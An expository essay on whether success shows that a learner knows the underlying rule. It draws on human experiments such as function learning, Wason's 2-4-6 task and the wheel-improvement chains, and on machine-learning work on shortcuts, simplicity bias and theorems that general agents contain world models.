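The allergy task allows only two answers, so it cannot show how far a person's idea of the rule is from the truth. Function-learning tasks, in which people learn how one quantity depends on another, do show this. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, asked 108 students to predict how much arousal different amounts of an unknown substance would cause. One bar showed the amount, on a scale from 0 to 100. The student set a second bar, on a scale from 0 to 250, to predict the arousal, and then saw the correct level. In 200 training trials, the amount was always between 30 and 70. The students then made 45 predictions without feedback, 15 inside that range, 15 below it and 15 above it.

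For a third of the students, the correct answers followed a curve that rises and then falls:

arousal = 210 − (amount − 50)² ÷ 12

Within the trained range, the curve is a shallow hump and arousal stays between 177 and 210. Outside that range, arousal drops steeply. The table compares the true values with the predictions of two people who do not know the curve. The first predicts the arousal that went with the most similar amount in training, while the second extends a straight line from the edge of the trained range.

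| Amount | True value | Most similar example | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (trained range) | 202 | 202 | 202 |
| 80 | 135 | 177 | 143 |
| 90 | 77 | 177 | 110 |
| 100 | 2 | 177 | 77 |

The students' predictions went well beyond any answer they had seen in training and followed the general shape of the function, with some systematic errors, so most students were not just repeating the nearest example. But they differed considerably from one another, especially on this curve. It made no difference whether students trained on 8, 20 or 50 amounts, although the researchers had thought that people who saw only a few different amounts, many times each, might rely more on memory.

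The model that best matched the students stores examples, and when it receives an unfamiliar amount, it works out a straight line from the examples nearby. It has no rule for the whole curve when training ends, and any abstraction happens during the test. At 80, the straight line misses by only 8, so a fairly good answer outside the trained range is weak evidence that someone has learned the function.

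McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2014), in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, used this kind of test to classify people as rule learners, whose predictions outside the range reflected the function, or exemplar learners, who had learned only the trained pairs. Rule learners tended to have more working memory. The same people then did quite different tasks, sorting things into categories, and exemplar learners were more likely to be swayed by incidental features that a new item shared with an old one. In another study, only the rule learners did well on a new sorting task after training on a category based on an abstract idea.

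Researchers have cautiously concluded that a tendency to memorise or to abstract might be a fairly stable characteristic of a person. Intelligence does not seem to fully explain this tendency. Maes and colleagues (2017) point out that the two were related in only one of the three function-learning experiments, and that the correlation across all three was weak (0.23). Outside the laboratory, McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Introductory Biology*, describe earlier studies of chemistry students in which people who abstracted did better on exam questions that required transfer, but not on questions that only required them to retain what they had learned. They also found a link between abstracting and transfer in biology exams.

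A stable tendency can still change. The students who had to remember digits went by similarity, and there is no reason to think that the natural memorisers had been put in that group by chance. *Individual Differences in Function Learning*, a dissertation that McDaniel supervised, notes that changing people's strategy can also improve transfer.

### Knowing a rule and not using it

After the allergy task, Don and colleagues asked their participants to describe any general rule they had noticed. Of 37 people, 28 described the opposites rule or both halves of it. Yet only 17 had followed the rule on the new pairs, so at least 11 people could state it and had not used it. Whether people could state the rule did not significantly predict whether they followed it. (The question came after the test, so some may have worked out the rule too late, or only when someone asked.)

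From a questionnaire alone, researchers would have wrongly concluded that the rule guided those 11 people's predictions. A transfer test shows which answers a person gives when the rule and similarity disagree. It requires no words, so it works with pigeons, and participants give the same kind of response as in training. This avoids much of the problem with the sugar factory questionnaires, which may have tested the wrong knowledge.

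But a person who fails a transfer test may know the rule and either not see that it applies or doubt that it should. Nobody told the allergists that one rule covered every food. In ordinary life, two foods that each make someone ill will probably do so together, so even someone who has noticed the rule could reasonably predict a reaction to banana with eggs. Don and colleagues therefore treat neither answer as correct. People also bring expectations to function learning. In *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a Purdue University dissertation, people tended to rely on their prior beliefs when extrapolating, even after learning the training function very well.

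Experiments on analogy show that people can know a rule but fail to notice that it applies. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had students read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. They then asked the students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that would also destroy healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 30% of the students found it without help, and about 75% did after a hint that the story might be useful. The hint added no information about rays or armies, so many of the students who had failed must already have had the idea they needed. Repeating a transfer test with a hint can therefore help distinguish people who lack a rule from people who have not thought to use it.

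Scoring can also hide that a person has learned a rule. A student in the function-learning experiment might realise that arousal rises and then falls, but misjudge how steeply, and get every prediction wrong. *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning* (2021) states the general point in its title.

### How success discourages testing

In the allergy and function tasks, the researchers chose the examples. People who choose their own can check a rule before relying on it, but they often choose examples that could not prove the rule wrong.

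In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would say whether each fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt sure of it. The rule was simply that the numbers increase.

Suppose a student thinks that the numbers go up by two. The student tries 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5, and hears "yes" each time. Each "yes" makes the student more confident, but none of these tests could have got a "no", because any numbers that go up by two also increase. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the guess was too narrow. Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule without announcing a wrong one first. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never reached a conclusion. The task became a standard illustration of confirmation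 bias, and researchers have since adapted it for language models.

In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha defended the students' approach, which they called a positive test strategy: testing cases that one's hypothesis predicts will work. How well it works depends on how much the hypothesis overlaps with the true rule. Suppose the true rule covers 10 of 100 possible cases, and a hypothesis also covers 10, six of them correctly. Testing a case that the hypothesis covers has a 4 in 10 chance of finding an error. Testing one of the other 90 has only a 4 in 90 chance, because the hypothesis missed four cases. When a rule covers a small share of cases, as many useful rules do, positive tests are the better way to find mistakes.

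Wason's task is a special case because the true rule covers everything that the usual guess covers and much more, so positive tests cannot reveal the error. The students' strategy was sensible in general, and they could not have learned from the answers they received that it was failing here. It seems fairer to blame the mismatch between strategy and task than to say that the students did not want to be proved wrong.

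People may also avoid an informative test because they could lose something by it. In a 1980 study, Judith Tschirgi gave children and adults several stories. In one, a baker runs out of ingredients and uses margarine instead of butter, honey instead of sugar and wholemeal flour instead of white. The cake turns out very well or very badly, and the baker believes that the honey is responsible. Participants chose how the baker should test this belief.

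Whether the cake was good or bad, the informative test is to go back to sugar and keep everything else the same. People tended to choose this test after a bad cake, but after a good one they tended to keep the honey and change the other ingredients. If the second cake is also good, the honey may be the reason, or none of the three ingredients may make any difference. The youngest children sometimes preferred to change everything after a bad cake.

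Tschirgi argued that people were sensible, in practical terms, to repeat what might have produced a good result and remove what might have produced a bad one. Like the people who had to bring a tank of sea animals to a target, they chose actions to get the outcome they wanted. This habit protects a good recipe, but a baker who follows it can make excellent cakes for years without finding out that the honey contributes nothing.

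## People who improve a device across generations without understanding it

The baker who never tests the honey may teach the recipe to a second baker, who tries a hotter oven, gets a better cake, and teaches the new version to a third. After a few more bakers, the cake could be excellent without any of them knowing why, and the recipe would still include the untested honey.

Researchers disagree about how much of human technology developed this way. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes two hypotheses. According to the "cognitive niche" hypothesis, people typically invent and refine tools within a single lifetime, and they need to understand cause and effect to do it. According to the "cultural niche" hypothesis, useful practices accumulate and combine over generations, often without their users understanding why they work. Researchers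 can't test what the inventors of the bow understood, so they have tried to recreate the process on a small scale.

### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment with university students in Lille. The students had to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes at right angles, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels. A student chose the positions on a computer, an experimenter set up the real wheel, and the student saw how fast it rolled.

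The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. The moment of inertia measures how much the wheel resists being spun faster, and it is lowest when all the weights are close to the axle. The centre of mass is the wheel's balance point. If the top and right-hand weights are further out than the other two, the balance point starts above and ahead of the axle, and the wheel accelerates better at first. But moving any weight outwards also raises the moment of inertia, so the fastest wheels are a compromise, for example with three weights close to the axle and the top one further out. A student who knew about only one of these variables could build a decent wheel but not the best one.

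The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each student had five tries. Everyone except the first student in a chain could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Students earned money for their own wheels and for the next student's first two, so they had a reason to hand on good ones. Each student then looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass.

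Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports that the wheels' average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, when the maximum possible was about 154. A typical wheel took about 29 seconds to travel a metre in the first generation and about 25 in the fifth, and the best possible wheel would have taken about 23.

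The students' understanding of the wheel did not improve along the chains. The first people averaged 4.6 out of 10 on the test, and the fifth and last people averaged 4.5. Random guessing among the three answers would average 3.3, so the students knew something about the wheel. Those with a background in physics or engineering did no better than the others. A small improvement is still possible, since the statistical estimate was compatible with a gain of up to a quarter of a point per generation, or one point over the whole chain.

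### Passing on a theory

In a second condition, with another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next person, beginning "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". These chains improved their wheels at about the same rate as the others, which suggests that the explanations didn't help. Their understanding also barely changed, although the last people in these chains did slightly better on the test than the last people in chains without theories.

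Part of the reason is that most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 people who inherited one, 15 received a theory about inertia and 17 a theory about the centre of mass. Only six received a theory covering both, and the other 18 received an irrelevant one.

The incomplete theories changed what people tried. Students who read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. On the test, they did better than students without a theory when the pairs differed in inertia, but worse when the pairs differed in centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about the centre of mass built lopsided wheels and showed the opposite pattern. Derex told Scientific American that such people "get stuck with a partially correct solution".

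A theory might do this by drawing attention away from the other variable, or by leading people to build wheels that could not reveal its effect. To find out, the researchers looked at students who had inherited no theory. Those who happened to build only balanced wheels also understood inertia better than the centre of mass, and those who built only unbalanced wheels again showed the reverse. So the narrower search is probably enough to explain the gap. Like Wason's students, who tested only numbers that fitted their guess, people with a theory about one variable collected evidence that could not show them what the theory left out.

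With only two variables, knowing more about one roughly made up for knowing less about the other. The researchers expect a one-variable theory to do more harm with a device like a bow, where many variables matter, because knowing more about one is unlikely to make up for knowing less about all the rest.

### Whether understanding really stayed the same

The finding depends on the test of understanding, which Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected was flawed. They believe that technology improves largely through technical reasoning, an ability to reason about the physical properties of objects, often without words, and to apply what one has learned to new situations. One of them recounts in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that they noticed "no difference" was not the correct answer for any of the ten pairs. Students who assumed that all three answers were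 equally common might have wrongly chosen "no difference" about a third of the time.

That flaw would have affected everyone in a chain, so it could not by itself make rising scores look flat, but it could make the rise harder to see. Someone who answers "no difference" to a third of the pairs can score at most about 7 out of 10, and a real improvement of three points would appear as two.

The Lyon group built a copy of the wheel and repeated the experiment in a study they published in 2021. They wrote new tests of understanding with 24 questions and without a "no difference" option, and added a control group who never worked with the wheel. This time both understanding and speed rose along the chains. People who had worked with the wheel also understood it better than people who had not, even if they had learned nothing from anyone else.

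The rise along the chains contradicts the Lille result, but the comparison with the control group does not, because people can learn from their own five tries without the fifth person learning more than the first. The rise may have occurred because people later in a chain see faster wheels and remember what they look like. They could then pick the faster of two wheels by its resemblance to the ones they remember, much as sugar factory players chose a workforce that had worked before. A better score on this kind of test therefore does not prove that they had learned the rule.

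Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version of the experiment in Gothenburg, with 90 people in 18 chains, and reported it in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They kept the ten pairs from Lille but removed the "no difference" option, and they scored the written theories from 0 to 4 for how accurately they described the two variables. The wheels again got faster. Scores on the pairs rose slightly but were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheels. Theory scores rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and people who wrote better theories built faster wheels.

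Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test with pairs was flawed because it asks people to compare wheels when they have practised building them. Shanks and St John objected to the sugar factory questionnaires on similar grounds. The criticism is reasonable, but the written theories are an imperfect measure too. Everyone in Gothenburg after the first generation had read a predecessor's theory, so a good theory may be partly copied. Theories and wheels also both improved along the chains, so their quality would be correlated even if neither had affected the other.

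In all three experiments, wheels got faster along the chain. The results differ on whether understanding also rose, and the answer seems to depend on how researchers measured it. The Lille result is best read as evidence that a device can improve greatly while its makers get little or no better at making predictions about it.

### Good guesses without a full explanation

Understanding may contribute to every improvement even if it does not increase. Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History made this point to Scientific American when the Lille study appeared. "Learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques," he said, noting that the students had avoided arrangements that made both acceleration and speed worse.

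The Lille researchers had also reported that, in both conditions, most wheels had their centre of mass either at the axle or above and ahead of it, where it helps. They accepted that these good guesses must have sped up the improvement, but could not tell whether the guesses came from a built-in sense of how objects move, from experience with similar objects or from school.

Derex and Boyd reply to Osiurak and his colleague Emanuelle Reynaud in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*. They argue that a device can improve without its makers coming to understand it better, and say they never claimed that reasoning plays no part. They add that laboratory tasks make reasoning look more powerful than it is, because a person can work out much more by looking at a simple wheel than by looking at a kayak. Someone in the Arctic also needs warm clothes and harpoons, and would not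 have time to work out all of these alone.

An earlier experiment partly supports both sides. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) compared people with computer programs that learned to make virtual objects. The human ability to reason was important in producing new inventions, but groups of people made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time.

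### What Hadza bow makers know

Students who spend half an hour with an unfamiliar wheel may not be representative of people who depend on a tool. The Hadza of northern Tanzania have hunted with bows for generations. More than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and hunters use bows to get most of the meat the Hadza eat. Boys start copying their elders' bow-making as early as age three.

Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow would affect the speed of the arrow or the noise of the shot. For example, they asked whether an arrow would go faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow took more strength to pull. They also asked how arrow speed would change with the brace height, which is the distance between the string and the inside of the bow. Harris, Wood and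 Boyd then compared the answers with the results of engineering research.

The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than aim for the best performance. Yet Harris calls the bow an "elegant solution" to a very complex problem, able to kill many kinds of prey in different environments.

Older men did not know more about cause and effect than younger ones, and no one stood out as an expert. This suggests that decades of making and using bows add little to a person's causal knowledge, though even the youngest men were already skilled and may have learned whatever practice can teach before the study. The questions also required answers in words, and a bow maker might adjust a bow correctly by feel while giving the wrong answer about it. But the researchers asked about particular changes to a bow, which is closer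 to what a maker does than explaining in general how bows work.

Harris told ASU News that the two hypotheses are compatible, since some features of the bow were more likely than others to be associated with causal knowledge. He does not think the result settles the question in favor of the cultural niche hypothesis.

### How a chain can succeed when nobody in it understands

Suppose the people in a chain knew nothing about wheels and set the weights at random. The best of one person's five wheels would on average be faster than 5/6 (83%) of all possible wheels. If each of five people made five random wheels and passed on the best one so far, the best of the 25 would on average be faster than 25/26 (96%). The last person would end up with a very good wheel, though nobody in the chain would have learned what makes a wheel fast.

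Real participants do much better than this because they guess well and start from a wheel that already works, but the same selection operates. A different form of it operates when training adjusts a neural network. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024), a review of such experiments, concludes that a chain can improve without accurate causal understanding as long as people selectively copy successful solutions. It also cites evidence for some form of this in pigeons.

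In the random example, one person who made all 25 wheels would do just as well as the chain. Some critics therefore argue that researchers should compare a chain with a lone person who has as much time as the whole chain. Derex and colleagues doubt that this is fair, partly because the lone person gets more practice and remembers earlier attempts, but may also get bored. The dispute matters for the claim that culture achieves more than individuals can, and matters less for what a good wheel shows about its maker. Still, a lone person who had built 25 wheels would have seen 25 results, which might be enough to work out the rule. The fifth person in a Lille chain had seen at most seven, five of their own and two inherited. Most of the slow wheels, which would have helped to explain the fast ones, had not been passed on.

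In the number puzzles and the sugar factory, one person could succeed without understanding the task. In a chain, several people share even the search for the solution, so the quality of the final wheel is poor evidence of what any one of them knows. The fifth person, for example, could do well by repeating the better of the two inherited wheels. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, apply this idea to human invention. They argue that inventors mostly recombine ideas already in circulation, which would explain why several people so often invent the same thing independently. They also argue that the same person will seem more creative in a larger population.

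Selection can also settle on the wrong design, because when everyone copies the best current version, an alternative that starts out worse may never get the improvements it needs. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up more than a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900. After Henry Ford introduced the cheaper Model T in 1908, electric cars largely vanished from American roads for a century.

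People who inherit a good product without understanding why it works are also poorly equipped to adapt when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes hypothetical arrow makers who use hawk feathers because hawks fly fast. The feathers actually work because they tend to form a spiral on the arrow. Someone who discovers this can make an even better arrow by twisting the feathers of turkeys, a more common bird, into the same shape. Makers who believe the old explanation would have no reason to try turkey feathers.

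The researchers in Lille and Gothenburg could have run a similar test by fixing one weight at the far end of its spoke and asking the last person in each chain to build a new wheel. That person could not then copy the inherited wheel, but someone who understood the two variables would know how to move the other three weights.

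## Why success does not require the rule

Someone who copies a fast wheel will do well until one of its weights jams. Some of the reasons people can succeed without knowing the rule apply to any learner, including a computer program. Machine learning researchers can state these reasons as arguments with explicit premises, which makes it easier to see where they stop applying.

### What a test score guarantees

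Developers usually test a trained model on examples that they held back from training. The theory behind this practice consists of theorems called generalisation bounds. In one of the simplest, a learner chooses from a list of H possible rules after seeing m examples. The examples must be independent draws from one probability distribution, so that each kind of case turns up with a fixed frequency. With probability at least 1 − η, every rule on the list then satisfies

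error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √((ln H + ln(1/η)) ÷ 2m)

The last term shrinks as the number of examples grows, so a rule that fits many examples will probably fit new ones, provided they come from the same distribution.

The caretaker always flips switches B and C together, but the lamp lights only when A and B are both on. With 256 possible rules, 1,000 independent observations and η = 0.05, the last term is about 0.065. An observer whose rule has fitted every observation can therefore be 95% confident that it will be wrong at most 6.5% of the time while the caretaker sets the switches. The shortcut "A and C" meets this guarantee with zero error, because it fails only when A is on with exactly one of the other two switches, and the caretaker never leaves them that way. If someone else sets the three switches at random, the shortcut is wrong a quarter of the time.

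A rule's error is the total probability of the cases it gets wrong. A shortcut that is wrong only on cases with zero probability therefore has the same error as the true rule, and more examples of the same kind cannot distinguish the two. In the training levels of the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so running right worked as well as looking for the coin. A learner may still settle on the true rule, perhaps because it expects rules of the right kind, but the bound on error does not explain why it does.

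In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models with similar scores on held-back examples. One of their examples is forecasting an epidemic from its early weeks. The standard model has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D for which that person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 a day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 (0.3 − 0.1) and when β is 0.7 and D is 2 (0.7 − 0.5). The early counts look the same, but the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with less than 5%. In the researchers' simulations, the arbitrary value from which the fitting started determined the forecast.

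Real networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary details of training such as the starting weights. On average, they labelled about 75.9% of ordinary test images correctly, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies' scores on ordinary images did little to predict which would do best on the pixelated ones.

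In an underspecified problem, a model with the right rule could score just as well as one with a shortcut, but training may not find it. In other cases, the training data favours the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink improved its predictions in training, so training would favour using it in every copy of the model.

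Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models that differed only in their random seeds. Early in training, the models' predictions of the next word became more alike, then diverged sharply. Later, the predictions slowly converged again in all but the smaller models, and did so faster in larger ones. This is evidence that larger models turn out more alike across seeds, but models that agree with one another may still share a shortcut.

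### One goal takes less information than the rule

Suppose a world has 100 states with four possible actions in each, and taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. To reach one goal from any state, an agent needs a policy, which specifies an action for every state. Choosing among four actions takes 2 bits, so the policy takes 100 × 2 = 200 bits. The rule of this world is a table giving the next state for each of the 400 combinations of state and action. Each entry is one of 100 states, which takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, so the table takes about 2,660 bits. An agent that always starts in the same state needs only a route, and a route of ten moves takes 20 bits.

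Many programs learn to complete a task without learning its rule. In model-free reinforcement learning, a program becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to rewards, but it never builds an explicit model of its surroundings. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) cites this as a prime example of how adaptive behaviour can emerge without such a model.

The bit count applies to a table with no pattern. If the world is a grid in which each action moves the agent one square unless a wall is in the way, a short description of that rule and a map of the walls can replace all 400 entries, and may take up less space than the policy. The count also covers only one goal. Separate policies for 14 goals would take 2,800 bits, already more than the table, and policies for all 100 possible destinations would take 20,000. An agent with the table could work out any of these policies,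 but it would have to search for a route each time. So the argument is strong for one goal in an irregular world and weakens as goals are added or the world becomes more regular.

### What a successful learner stops seeing

A learner that gets its data by acting also sees only the results of the actions it takes. In the world with 100 states, an agent with a fixed policy takes one action in each state, so it can observe at most 100 of the table's 400 entries. The other 300, about 2,000 bits, stay unknown. An agent that repeats a ten-move route sees the same ten entries however often it succeeds, so its experience can never distinguish between two rules that match on those entries.

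To address this problem, programmers usually make the agent take some actions at random, but a little randomness mostly leads it to states close to its route. If the agent picks one of four moves at random 5% of the time, its chance of making one particular wrong move is 0.05 ÷ 4, or 1.25%. The chance of reaching a state that requires five particular wrong moves in a row is about three in ten billion.

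The argument depends on the learner using only its own experience and having no reason to explore. Programmers can change these conditions by rewarding an agent for visiting unfamiliar states or by training it on records of other agents. In an unpredictable world, even an agent with a fixed policy sometimes reaches new states by chance.

### Features that are easy to learn

When several rules fit the data, which one a network learns depends partly on how easy each is to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half of the picture was enough to sort the two classes. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test pictures, the trained networks did no better than chance. Shuffling the vehicles instead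 made essentially no difference. The networks relied on the digits alone, which are the easier half to learn.

In artificial data, the researchers could measure simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary between two classes. Networks relied on a simple feature that could be right at most 95% of the time and ignored more complex features that could have been right every time, so the bias toward simple features could lower even ordinary test scores.

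Shah and colleagues only conjectured that this holds widely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. It supplies a definition and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than those in practical use. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), researchers have found the bias even in networks with random weights, so it may come partly from how networks are built. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes the bias as generally good for generalisation, with effects that vary by task.

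*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies the original finding. It returns to the digits and vehicles and ranks by strength the components of what a network has learned. Judging by the top-ranked components, networks generally do learn the vehicles. A network may therefore learn a feature that barely affects its answers, much as some people in the allergy task could state the opposites rule but did not use it.

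A network can also stop relying on a shortcut during training. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that this happens once the shortcut fits the common examples almost perfectly. Suppose the shortcut works on 990 examples and fails on 10. At first the network's predictions are uncertain for all of them, and the 990 have 99 times as much influence on its weights as the 10. In a common training method, an example's influence is proportional to the probability the network still gives to the wrong answer. Once that probability has fallen to 0.1% for the common examples and risen to 99.9% for the exceptions, the 990 have a combined influence of about 1 and the 10 have about 10. A network capable of learning the harder feature can then switch to it. This requires at least some exceptions in the training data, and the caretaker never provides any.

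Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice of feature as a matter of cost. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data:

total cost = bits to describe the model + (number of examples × extra bits per example)

The extra bits measure how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Here are three models with invented numbers. The first uses a shortcut, the second uses the feature that matters, and the third uses every available cue, including ones that will be useless elsewhere.

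| Examples | Shortcut: 100 bits, plus 0.5 per example | Right feature: 600 bits, plus 0.1 per example | Every cue: 3,000 bits, plus none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 700 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 1,600 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 50,100 | 10,600 | 3,000 |

The theory predicts that a network will use the shortcut up to 1,250 examples and the right feature from there to 24,000. Beyond that, there is enough data to justify the added complexity of using the unreliable cues. Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits that had informative colours (an easy shortcut) and watermarks (which a network had to memorise one by one). Networks moved between features in the predicted order. So more data can remove one shortcut and later introduce another. It cannot help if the shortcut and the true rule fit the examples equally well, because the true rule is then more complex without fitting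 any better.

### When success does require a model

All of this concerns success under steady conditions, mostly at one goal. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems about agents that succeed much more widely, and these suggest that such success does require learning the rule.

The first theorem, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), covers agents that cope with changes to their surroundings. The agent makes a decision whose payoff depends on the state of the world, but the decision does not change the world. Someone may intervene on any of the world's variables, or on a random mixture of them, and tell the agent about it. The theorem assumes that some of these changes alter which decision is best. If the agent still makes the best decision after every such change, then in almost all tasks its decisions determine the complete causal model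 of everything that affects the payoff. If it falls slightly short of the best payoff, the error in the model recovered from its decisions grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be lost.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat patients without examining them, and a decision is right if it treats a sick patient or leaves a healthy one alone. The doctor hears that an outbreak has infected a random fraction q of the patients. The others are sick at their usual rate, p. A perfect doctor starts treating once more than half of all patients are likely to be sick:

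q + (1 − q) × p > 0.5

If the doctor switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2. An observer can then tell the doctor that the other patients have all had a vaccine, and repeat the exercise. If the doctor now switches at q = 0.444, the vaccine must reduce p to 0.1. The observer can thus work out what the vaccine does from the doctor's decisions, although the doctor never described it.

The second theorem keeps the world the same and varies the goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals ("reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher") or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure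 rate δ, which means that its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. An observer can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.8 and the agent is perfect on goals of depth 101, the estimate is within 0.057 of P. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the estimate is still within 0.08. In the world with 100 states and no randomness, P is always 0 or 1, so the error bound is zero and the agent's policy must contain the whole table of 2,660 bits.

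The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a door 80% of the time. The robot can succeed in two ways: press a left button and then open the door at most r times in ten pushes, or press a right button and then open it more than r times. The right button is the better choice when r is 7, with a 68% chance of success, and the left button is better when r is 8, with a 62% chance. A perfect robot therefore switches buttons when r reaches 8, and an observer can infer that about eight pushes in ten succeed. A less reliable robot may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate rougher.

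Richens and colleagues also proved that agents with only immediate goals need no such model. If every goal concerns the next state, the agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. Even a perfect agent's choices therefore don't limit what any single probability could be. The sugar factory is close to this case because a player can aim for the target afresh each month. This may be why remembered instances work so well there.

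In the second theorem, "contain" means only that the information is present in the policy. The researchers note that this does not show that the agent uses the information to plan. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, so the theorem does not establish that there is a process that carries out the rule.

A model that is good enough for new goals may be inadequate when its surroundings change. If two variables always change together within a step, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which one causes the other, but it needs to know this once somebody intervenes on one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed surroundings requires strictly more knowledge than coping with changed goals.

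### How realistic the conditions are

The second theorem as stated requires competence at every goal up to a given depth, although its proof uses only n of them. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the depth has no limit, no imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and present state can meet this requirement. For any failure rate below 100%, the agent will fail more often than that on some sufficiently long goal. Small weaknesses multiply. If an agent's chance of success at one step is 1% below the best possible, and a goal needs that step 100 times, its overall chance is 37% of the best possible. With 1,000 repetitions it is practically zero.

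Broad competence on average may be enough in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's guarantee worthless. Yet they recovered fairly accurate models, and the average error fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem would predict. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a very small world.

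Lu and colleagues replaced the single guarantee with one for each transition. If an agent does well on goals that depend on one transition, its choices must reflect that transition's probability accurately, even if it is wrong about others. They tested this in a 625-state maze, using agents that had learned from limited random walks and knew nothing about moves they had never tried. An agent could fetch a key and open a door when the researchers put both in places their method had certified, but it often went in loops when they put a pen and paper in uncertified places. These agents planned with an explicit model from the start, so the experiment tests how well one can find the reliable parts of a model. It does not test whether a model-free learner acquires a model. The method also needs the true probabilities, or good estimates of them, to decide which transitions to certify.

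The theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the world, and showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough. Oddly, a sufficiently good agent's choices must reveal the hidden probabilities even if every state looks identical. Cifuentes explains that this happens because the goals are stated in terms of the hidden states and the agent has unlimited time. After choosing its first action, the agent can move at random and succeed as often as any agent could, without finding out whether it has succeeded. The result might not hold if the goals concerned only what the agent can see, or if time mattered.

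Both DeepMind theorems also assume that someone tells the agent which task or change it faces, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes this assumption. Without it, the agent's memory of its experience must contain information about the world. For the causal theorem, Richens and Everitt note that announced changes are easier to cope with than unannounced ones, so an agent that copes with unannounced changes needs at least the same knowledge.

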